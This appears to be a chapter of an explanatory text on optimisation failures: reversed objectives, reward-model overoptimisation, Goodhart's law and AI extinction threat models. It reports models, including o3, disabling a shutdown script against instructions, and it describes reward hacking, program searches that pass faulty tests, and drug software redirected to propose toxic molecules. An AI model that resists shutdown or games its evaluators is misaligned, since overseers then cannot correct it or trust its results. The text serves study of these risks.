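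Branwen's prediction has held up well. In 2026 companies sell language models as agents that run commands, edit files and use websites. Users can often choose between approving each step and letting the agent carry on, so Karnofsky's distinction between a tool and an agent is now often a user setting. Ngo was right that a model could reason well and still lose track of a long task, as the models of 2021 did. But developers treated this as a defect, and the models of 2026 can keep to a task for far longer.

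There is also some evidence of instrumental convergence, but it is hard to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies risky behaviour in AI, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and o3 occasionally did so even when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with instructions that clearly gave the shutdown priority over the problems, and the behaviour disappeared. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more. That makes a drive for self-preservation unlikely, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that staying on helps to finish the task and that nobody has told the system clearly enough that something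 else matters more.

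## Two searches run with the objective reversed

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed a sign in the objective and trained a language model to write the text its human raters most disliked. A drug company later reversed part of its software's objective on purpose, to find out how easily the software could design poisons.

### The sign error at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a chosen style, such as a cheerful one. Paid labellers read four continuations of each passage and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which text people will prefer. They then trained GPT-2 by trial and error to write text that the reward model scored highly.

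A high score was not enough, because text can score well for cheerfulness and still be incoherent. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the opening passage, *y* the continuation and *r* the reward model's score. The original model writes *y* with probability *ρ* and the retrained one with probability *π*, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the retrained model favours text that the original would hardly ever have written, the fraction is large and the reward falls. The model that does best under this rule is

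$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This resembles the outcome pump, since it starts from a base distribution (here, ordinary English) and makes the high-scoring outcomes more likely.

Then somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Negating the whole of *R* would normally produce gibberish, because the model would then earn reward for drifting. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The paper doesn't print the faulty code, but its description fits two flips that cancelled out for the penalty and left only the score reversed:

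$$R_{\text{bug}}(x,y) = -r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Training therefore still held GPT-2 close to normal English, but now pushed it towards the lowest scores. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. These were meant to keep such text out, but they made it the lowest-scoring text available, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage.

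The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run ended. They proposed letting any labeller halt a training run that was going wrong, as Toyota's Andon cord lets factory workers stop the production line. The proposal suggests that labellers were reading the output as it got worse. Their low ratings could not correct the model, because the reversed sign meant it was rewarded for them.

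OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The output was maximally bad only by the labellers' standard and only among fluent continuations of 24 tokens. The bug that caused it did no lasting damage.

### A drug search that rewarded toxicity

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses software to propose molecules that might become medicines. The software normally raises a molecule's score if it predicts a useful effect on a disease and lowers the score if it predicts toxicity. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked the company to speak at a conference about how people might misuse such technology. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company, with two co-authors, described their preparation for the talk in *Nature Machine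 Intelligence* in 2022. They admitted that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". For the talk, they changed the software to reward predicted toxicity and ran it.

In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. A later set of slides by Ekins, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reproduces the first page of the paper with these figures.

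The researchers meant the paper as a warning and withheld the details of their method. Spiez Laboratory reviewed the text before they submitted it, and Ekins says the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. He still asks whether they should have published it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that they recommended controlled access to such models, ethical training for students and a hotline for reporting misuse. They also briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

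The figure of 40,000 counts predictions, since nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the optimiser's curse makes the highest predictions likely to be overestimates. The output included known weapons, which suggests that some of the predictions were right, but this doesn't show how many of the new molecules would be toxic or how many a chemist could make. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, rightly concludes that the test showed how easily people can redirect such a search and how much it then turns up, but not that any particular molecule is toxic.

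*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply to the paper, called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This is a fair point about weapons, since an attacker has little need for a new poison when old ones work. The original authors answer, as King's College London also reports, that many companies make molecules to order and few checks would stop them from making a toxic one. Neither argument affects the narrower finding that a small change to its objective could make the same software search for poisons instead of medicines.

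### What the two cases have in common

In both cases only part of the objective was reversed, and the rest of the system still worked. The drug software could still design plausible molecules, and GPT-2 could still write English, which is why its output was harmful. If OpenAI's bug had also reversed the effect of the drift penalty, the model would probably have written useless but inoffensive gibberish.

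That also explains why a reversed objective is worse than a random one. Suppose a program picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 possible endings for a story. The table gives invented values for each kind of ending and the chance that the program picks it. The random objective gives every ending a random score, so each is equally likely to be picked.

| Kind of ending | How many | Value of each to readers | Intended objective | Random objective | Reversed objective |
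|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delightful | 1 | +10 | 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Decent | 49 | +2 | 0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Gibberish | 900 | 0 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Unpleasant | 49 | −2 | 0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Obscene | 1 | −10 | 0% | 0.1% | 100% |
| **Average value** | | | **+10** | **0** | **−10** |

A search with a random objective picks the obscene ending once in a thousand tries, while a search with the objective reversed picks it every time. If the list grew to a million endings and only one was obscene, the first search would almost never pick it, but the second still would. The harm from reversing an objective therefore depends on how well the original described what people value. Reversing a careless objective is less dangerous because what it scored lowest might be merely dull.

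The example assumes that most candidates are harmless, which is true of strings of text but may not be true of plans for a powerful machine. If instrumental convergence holds, even a random objective could be catastrophic, because it could lead such a machine to take resources that people need. The question is then whether a reversed objective could be even worse.

### Reversed rewards in training

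Training a language model is also much less thorough than picking the top item from a list. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses what happens when the grader that marks a model's answers makes mistakes. In this analysis, the outcome depends on one number:

$$J = P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right answer}) - P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong answer})$$

A grader that passes 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.7, so the model learns, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. A grader that tosses a coin has a *J* of zero and pushes the model in neither direction. If somebody swaps the first grader's verdicts, it passes 10 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones, so *J* is −0.7 and wrong answers spread until they dominate. Reversed rewards are also worse than random ones in the table.

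In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that certain models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were negatively correlated with the right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from two other families gained little or got worse.

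Researchers disagree about why the model improved. One explanation is that a feature of the training method strengthens habits the model already had, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60 per cent of each test problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, while a Llama model managed 3.8 per cent. In either case, the improvement would come from something already in the model. A rising test score is therefore poor evidence that the reward has the right sign, and these results don't show that a reversed reward is safe.

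### Objectives that are safer to reverse

A bug like OpenAI's would matter far more in a system with real power. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, considers outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone, such as an AI keeping people alive to torment them. He thinks few designs would lead there, because an AI would have to single out such outcomes, and most simple goals don't. But if developers gave an AI a perfect description of human values, *V*, flipping one sign would make it maximise −*V* and aim for what people dread most. A blackmailer could also use the description to work out which threats against the AI would be most effective.

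Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy term, *W*, under which the worst thing in the universe is a piece of paper with a certain code written on it. If the sign then flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But an AI able to redesign itself would have a reason to remove the decoy. Nobody would make these papers unless the AI's goals mentioned them, so the AI could best prevent them by deleting *W* from its successor. Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that would happen now and then anyway and giving it only a small weight, so that the AI puts little effort into preventing it.

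He prefers to solve this by leaving the information out. An early AI would do limited tasks and avoid side effects in general, apart from those its operators had approved. If people labelled examples for it, they would give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label. Reversing the sign would then not direct the AI towards anything worse than death, because the objective wouldn't distinguish such fates from death.

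In the story example, if the objective scores the obscene ending −2, the same as the unpleasant ones, a reversed search picks one of those 50 endings at random. It picks the obscene one only 2 per cent of the time, and the average value rises from −10 to −2.16. A search with the correct objective still finds the delightful ending. But if all the good endings and the gibberish were removed, that search would be as likely to pick the obscene ending as any of the others.

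The remedy has a drawback, because an objective that leaves out differences people care about can't be trusted with decisions that depend on them, such as whether to prolong the life of a patient in agony. Yudkowsky accepts that his principle rules out an early AI that tries to learn all human values. Ten years earlier he had argued that no wish smaller than an entire human morality was safe. The two positions are consistent only if people can keep the early AI's tasks narrow enough for a small objective to be adequate. In drug design, software that can't recognise toxic molecules can't be used to find them by reversing its score, but it can't keep them out of medicines either.

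The remedy is also harder to apply to language models, which learn from ordinary text what people find horrible. Developers could leave that knowledge out of the objective, but the model would still have it. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) show that a small amount of further training can reverse a judgement a model has already learned. They trained two existing reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. Before this training, one of the models never preferred the harmful answer in tests of eight kinds of advice. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in 86 to 97 per cent of pairs across the seven kinds it had not been trained on. The reversal was less complete for open-ended questions, where the model preferred the harmful answer in 17 per cent of pairs after the medical training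 and 37 per cent after the financial training.

### How likely a serious sign error is

OpenAI's bug prompted a forum debate, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about whether a similar mistake could be catastrophic. One participant put the chance below one in a million for an AI trained from scratch on the reversed objective, because it would most likely fail to learn anything and people would switch it off long before it was dangerous. The same participant thought the error more plausible if developers inserted a goal into an already very capable AI, but doubted that anyone would build one that way. Another participant first estimated the chance at about one in 3,000, then lowered it to about one in 30,000, which still seemed far too high for an outcome that bad.

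GPT-2 could already write when OpenAI gave it a new objective, and developers still usually train a language model on text first and on rewards afterwards. Training in that order makes a competent system with a reversed objective more likely than the lowest estimate implies. It doesn't make a catastrophe likely, because the error would also have to go uncorrected until somebody gave the model power.

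Developers have easier ways to prevent such errors than redesigning the objective. One participant in the debate thought that an extra hour of reading the code would have caught OpenAI's bug. Programmers can also test the reward on examples before training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes tests that caught three ways of exploiting a draft reward. Those tests could not detect missing inputs. In a pilot run, part of the reward received no instructions to check against and scored zero without an error message. The training program now will not start if those instructions are missing from the data.

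A test for a reversed sign could simply check whether a cheerful sentence scores higher than an obscene one. It would have to use the final score used in training, after the penalty and every other adjustment, because OpenAI's bug came from a change to the code and its reward model would probably still have ranked such sentences correctly. General benchmarks are a weaker check. The reward model that Puri and Prakash turned towards harmful advice lost only about 5 points of its original 83.8 on a standard test, and it still scored higher than the other reward model did before any tampering.

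## Searching against a learned score

OpenAI accidentally trained GPT-2 towards the opposite of what its labellers wanted by flipping the sign of the score. A search can also find a bad answer when the score has the right sign and only small errors. This is more common, because a reward model learns from a limited number of human choices and always misjudges some answers. The optimizer's curse implies that the highest-scoring answer will tend to be worse than its score suggests. Sometimes the answer itself also gets worse as the search widens, which the curse doesn't imply. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

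### A model in place of human judges

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive, because detecting small changes in quality takes a great many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90 per cent of these comparisons, then searched for answers that a proxy scored highly. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could follow both the gold score and the proxy score throughout the search.

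They searched in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a question and the search returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that went wrong with GPT-2, changes the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers.

To measure how far a search has moved from the base distribution, the researchers used the KL divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the search makes it, then average this over the answers the search returns. Best-of-n has an exact formula. Rank every answer the model might write by its proxy score, and let *u* be the fraction that score lower than a given answer. Picking the best of *n* makes that answer *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, so

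$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The distance is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It grows slowly with the number of samples, so 1,000 samples give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give only 10.

### The overoptimisation curves

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score:

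$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

*R* is the gain over the original model, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. *a* describes how fast the gain grows at first, and *b* describes how fast the proxy's faults reduce it. Each search method has its own values of *a* and *b*, and *b* shrinks as the proxy gets larger.

An invented case with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 shows the shape of the best-of-n curve.

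| Answers sampled (*n*) | KL (nats) | *d* | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.6 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Ten samples provide most of the benefit. The true score peaks at about 150 samples and then falls slowly, until at 24 million the search provides no benefit. The proxy score rises the whole way, so someone watching only that score would think the search was making steady progress.

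The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to finished data. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure, and they note that it probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

They also found that a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to get the same effect, so a given number of nats doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both. A KL penalty like the one in the GPT-2 experiment didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early, though the researchers warn that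 other training settings might give a different result.

### Why more search can make answers worse

Suppose the proxy score *S* is the gold score *G* plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed (they follow the bell curve). The expected gold score of an answer with proxy score *s* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}\,\bigl(s-\mathbb{E}[S]\bigr)$$

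If the noise in the proxy score varies as much as the gold score, each extra proxy point corresponds to an average gain of half a point in the gold score. Answers with higher proxy scores are therefore still better on average, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline in the gold score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and a strong search will return rambling answers. The researchers had seen models do this in other experiments. Fresh labels should help, because people can compare the odd answers the search has started to find. If developers retrain the proxy over *k* equal stages and the coefficients stay constant, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term, *b·d·*ln *k*. They did not test that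 prediction.

### Newer experiments

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with up to 8,192 samples. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak gain by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, plain ln *M* fitted about as well, so it is more certain that the gain grows slowly than that it follows this exact formula.

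They also prove an upper limit on the gain when true scores are normally distributed:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *σ* is the spread of the true scores, *K* the KL divergence allowed and *p* the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds the second term, searching harder can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln *n* − 1, so this suggests increasing the number of samples roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

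Other experiments give conflicting evidence on how common a decline is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and avoids the fall with a pessimistic correction to the score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 256 answers to each problem in the same set and found no statistically clear fall with any of four reward models. It counted correct answers instead of relying on a gold model, which might share faults with its proxies.

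They did find a clear fall in accuracy on a harder set, MATH-500, but only after hiding the questions from one reward model and showing it the answers alone. Accuracy then peaked at four samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The clear fall disappeared when they masked the question but kept its place in the conversation. This suggests that the unfamiliar format lowered accuracy more than the missing information did. On public data with 32 answers per question, falls were rare and occurred only in code generation.

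A smooth rise up to 256 samples doesn't guarantee that the rise will continue to a million. Gui and colleagues prove that, with *n* samples, a fault confined to a fraction *δ* of the top answers can change the average result by at most about *nδ* times the range of possible quality. A fault that affects one answer in a million is unlikely to show up in a test with 256 samples, but it could dominate a search of a few million.

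### The top of the ranking

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly. That average can be misleading, because a search returns answers only from the top of the ranking. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent nearly half the time. Let *Q(u)* be the average true quality of answers at rank *u*. The expected quality of the winner is then

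$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

As *n* grows, the weight *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards *u* = 1. If *Q* keeps rising up to *u* = 1, more samples never make the results worse. Results can decline only if *Q* falls somewhere, usually among answers so rare that they hardly affect the reward model's average accuracy. In one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues, the proxy ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly, yet best-of-n results still declined.

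Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four patterns as *n* grows. True quality may improve throughout, get worse throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They conclude that it can change direction at most once, which would make the best *n* easy to find. This conclusion is too strong, because quality can change direction twice. Suppose the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of answers have a true quality of 0, the next 40 per cent 10, the next 49 per cent 9 and the top 1 per cent 10. The average quality of the selected answer rises from 8.5 with one sample to 9.2 with two, falls to just under 9.1 with six and then climbs towards 10. Gui and colleagues' result, that *V* changes direction no more often than *Q* does, is safer.

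Whether *Q* turns down depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues assume that true quality has an upper limit and that the errors are independent of quality. With normally distributed errors, the winner's expected quality approaches the best possible. With Laplace errors, whose chance shrinks exponentially with their size, it levels off above the average for an unsearched answer. With heavy-tailed errors, whose chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, it eventually falls back to that average. An error of 100 is far rarer than one of 99 under a normal distribution, so a better answer, which can reach the same score with a slightly smaller error, is much more likely to get there. The two errors are almost equally likely under a heavy-tailed distribution, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

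The size of the errors may also depend on an answer's quality, and then even normally distributed errors can be harmful. Suppose half of a model's answers are good (worth 1) and half are bad (worth 0), and the proxy adds errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the good answers and 2 to the bad ones. Among answers that score above 1, 62 per cent are good. Above 3, only 25 per cent are, and above 5 about one in 200. A light search therefore does better than picking at random, but a heavy search does much worse. This pattern is plausible for a learned proxy, because answers can be bad in many more ways than they can be good, and the training data will include few of the bad ways.

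### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can completely fail to guard against errors in the reward. The proxy reward is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. If *X* is heavy-tailed, a model can get a very high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no increase in true value.

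It does this by behaving normally nearly all the time and very rarely giving an answer with a gigantic error. Suppose errors above *t* originally have a probability of 1/*t*³. If the model raises the probability of an error above 1,000 to one in 1,000, its average reward goes up by more than 1, while its behaviour diverges from the original by about 0.013 nats. With errors above a million, a similar gain requires a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. If the original probability were *e*⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, a gain of 1 would require about 1 nat however large the errors were, because large errors would be so much rarer to begin with. The penalty can then discourage this strategy. If errors that aren't heavy-tailed are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true value grow without limit.

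Kwa and colleagues found no clear heavy tails in two open reward models. They also used an adversarial search to find strings with unusually high rewards. If a model gave the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time, its average reward would rise by only 0.026, while its KL divergence from the original model would exceed 13 nats, about the same as from choosing the best of 1.7 million samples. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the declines in the gold-model experiments, unless OpenAI's reward models were unlike the open ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors in those experiments depended on quality.

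Other rewards might still be heavy-tailed, such as a trading system's profits, because financial returns include rare but enormous gains and losses. Developers could cap the reward, but then a large loss and a ruinous one would receive the same reward.

### Weak, strong and benign forms

Economists who give examples of Goodhart's law rarely distinguish useless targets from harmful ones. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when excessive optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form and define all three by what happens among candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises.

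| Form | Correlation between proxy and goal | Average value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | shrinks to zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

The benign form occurs when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. Among the highest scorers, the proxy barely correlates with quality, but average quality still rises as the score threshold does. A weak correlation at the top therefore doesn't show that optimisation has stopped working. By these definitions, what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart is only the weak form, because the model ends up no better than it started.

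For the strong form, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is near its minimum of zero. Raising the proxy then selects for large errors and drives the goal towards zero. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. It is therefore unsafe to judge a proxy by how heavy the error's tail is without also knowing which candidates have the large errors.

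### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also omit something people value, as Dantzig's diet program omitted a limit on salt. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analyse this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

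If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective will be at its floor. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one of them slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four numbers can't total more than 100. Suppose each floor is zero, the site starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the objective mentions only revenue and engagement. The optimiser can first use up the spare resources, which raises both to about 3.7 and the total from 18 to 19.5. After that, it can improve its score only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. It ends with about 7.1 each for revenue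 and engagement, zero for the other two and a total of 14.1. The true total rises and then falls much as it did in the experiments, although no random error is involved.

A second theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective will eventually push people's utility below any given level, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Utility and the resources a state requires must both be continuous and increase with every attribute. For any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must also form a compact set. Roughly, this means that no endless series of trades, in which one attribute keeps falling while others rise, can keep people at that level. The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient for this guarantee.

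In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Meeting the condition doesn't show that any actual optimisation does harm, because the floors may not be low enough. If the website had started with 3 of everything, a total of 12, the same optimisation would have raised the total to 14.1. The condition also excludes every measure of utility with a worst possible level, even though optimisation can obviously do damage in those cases too.

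Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible world with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. The website that starts at 18 meets this condition, because the best possible total with no well-being is 17.3. This test is more useful because people only have to compare the present with worlds that lack one thing, which they can often do without measuring utility precisely. However, like the original theorems, it describes where an optimiser ends up if nobody stops it, not how soon the harm begins.

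Revising the objective as the world changes could prevent the loss. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves that a suitable series of objectives leads to the best state. To choose those objectives, though, people would have to know how much each attribute matters at each moment, and Neth points out that they use proxies because they can't measure such things.

### When more search is harmless

An inaccurate score can be safe to optimise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, so the constant has no effect, and neither does any other distortion that keeps answers in the correct order. Further search is also harmless on average if the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. An incomplete objective does no damage if the omitted attributes don't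 compete with the ones it includes, or if even their lowest possible values are acceptable.

Developers can rarely confirm these conditions, because they would need to know the true quality of the rare answers that a strong search returns. They can more easily compare values of *n* on questions with trusted answers and then search no harder than they have tested. Gui and colleagues set such limits with half of their data and checked them on the other half. The limits helped where the top of the ranking was faulty, and did about as well as a softer form of best-of-n that sometimes picks lower-scoring answers. Quantilizers are another way to avoid the extreme top of the ranking. Searches have also found faults to exploit in programs meant to check each answer exactly.

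### From a falling score to extinction

A decline in the laboratory shows that a proxy stops tracking quality at some point, but it is not by itself evidence of a coming catastrophe. In the illustration above, a search through 24 million samples does no better than the original model's average answer, which wastes computing but does nothing worse. The fitted formula implies unlimited losses as *d* increases. But with the same coefficients, reaching *d* = 8 would take more than 10²⁸ samples, and every one would still be text that the original model might have written. A catastrophe requires terrible outcomes among the candidates, a proxy that scores them highly and a search that reaches them before anybody intervenes.

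The same experiments are weak evidence of safety. Gao and colleagues warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are. Their gold score also can't show mistakes in human judgement, such as approving an answer that only looks right.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known cases of reward hacking (exploiting faults in a score) are benign and that developers can usually repair the objective, but argue that this changes as systems become more capable. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe in the same setting. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and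 produces valuable results. This pattern resembles the overoptimisation curve, but with a much deeper fall. They say their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce, but a proof can't establish that the real world meets its conditions.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model would need to contain to test the most extreme claim, that almost any goal leads to human extinction if a system pursues it far enough. They take no position on whether the claim is true. They start from a common argument for it, which holds that people can't specify their values perfectly, so instrumental convergence would lead a system to dismantle the surroundings that humans depend on, and a powerful enough system would get around any restrictions.

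The model must represent concepts such as "human" and "harm" in terms of simpler parts, since labelling an action "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying values. The system must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything, and human extinction must be a possible outcome. The model must also include at least one way around restrictions, such as people or institutions the system can influence, the ability for the system to copy itself, restrictions located inside the world where the system can tamper with them, or events the designer did not foresee. Finally, someone must have tried to make the model resemble reality.

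None of the work above meets these requirements. The gold-model experiments include no surroundings that the optimiser could dismantle, and the website model treats well-being as a basic number that the optimiser can raise or lower directly. Both help explain how a score and a goal diverge, but that is only one step of the argument.

For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to work out the system's best strategy. Kovarik and colleagues observe that every requirement makes this harder by complicating the model. They raise the possibility that current scientific methods can't detect the risk even if it is real. Their requirements come from one version of the argument, and researchers can still study its steps separately, for instance by testing whether systems get around restrictions in low-stakes settings. But people can't rely on either the mild declines in these experiments or the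 theorems about unlimited loss to judge how likely extinction is.

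## Program search and faulty evaluators

For many technical problems, people can write an evaluator instead of training a reward model. The evaluator is an ordinary program that runs each candidate and measures the result. For example, it can check whether a sorting program sorts and how long it takes, without relying on anyone's opinion. But evaluators have bugs too, and a strong search tends to find them, so searching against an evaluator is less safe than it looks.

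Researchers knew that program search could exploit faulty tests long before language models could write code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects anecdotes from people who evolve programs by mutation and selection. One search, meant to repair a faulty sorting program, produced a version that always returned an empty list. It passed because the test only looked for numbers in the wrong order.

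### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also evolves programs, but a language model makes the mutations. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, the system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks programs from its collection, mostly high-scoring ones, and puts them in a prompt with the user's instructions.
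2. The language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and gives it a score.
4. The best programs that work correctly join the collection, and the next round starts from there.

The system also keeps some variety in the collection, for example by evolving several separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most of these experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for answers. The evaluator gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and scored it by the best answer it found. A single slow request to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

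This method gives the evaluator far more candidates to judge. A run might use thousands of programs, and if each one tries millions of candidates, the total is in the billions, so even a very rare fault in the evaluator may show up.

### What the search found

Most of the problems were to find a mathematical object with some extreme property. One example involves the kissing number, the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions and unknown in 11. AlphaEvolve found an 11-dimensional arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record.

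AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer to most of the problems and improved on several. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) highlights new results on the Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set that contains a line in every direction, and an optimal arrangement of tiles for a question from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve also failed in some cases. In one test with a known answer of about 1.568, it reached 1.508 on its own and about 1.533 with hints.

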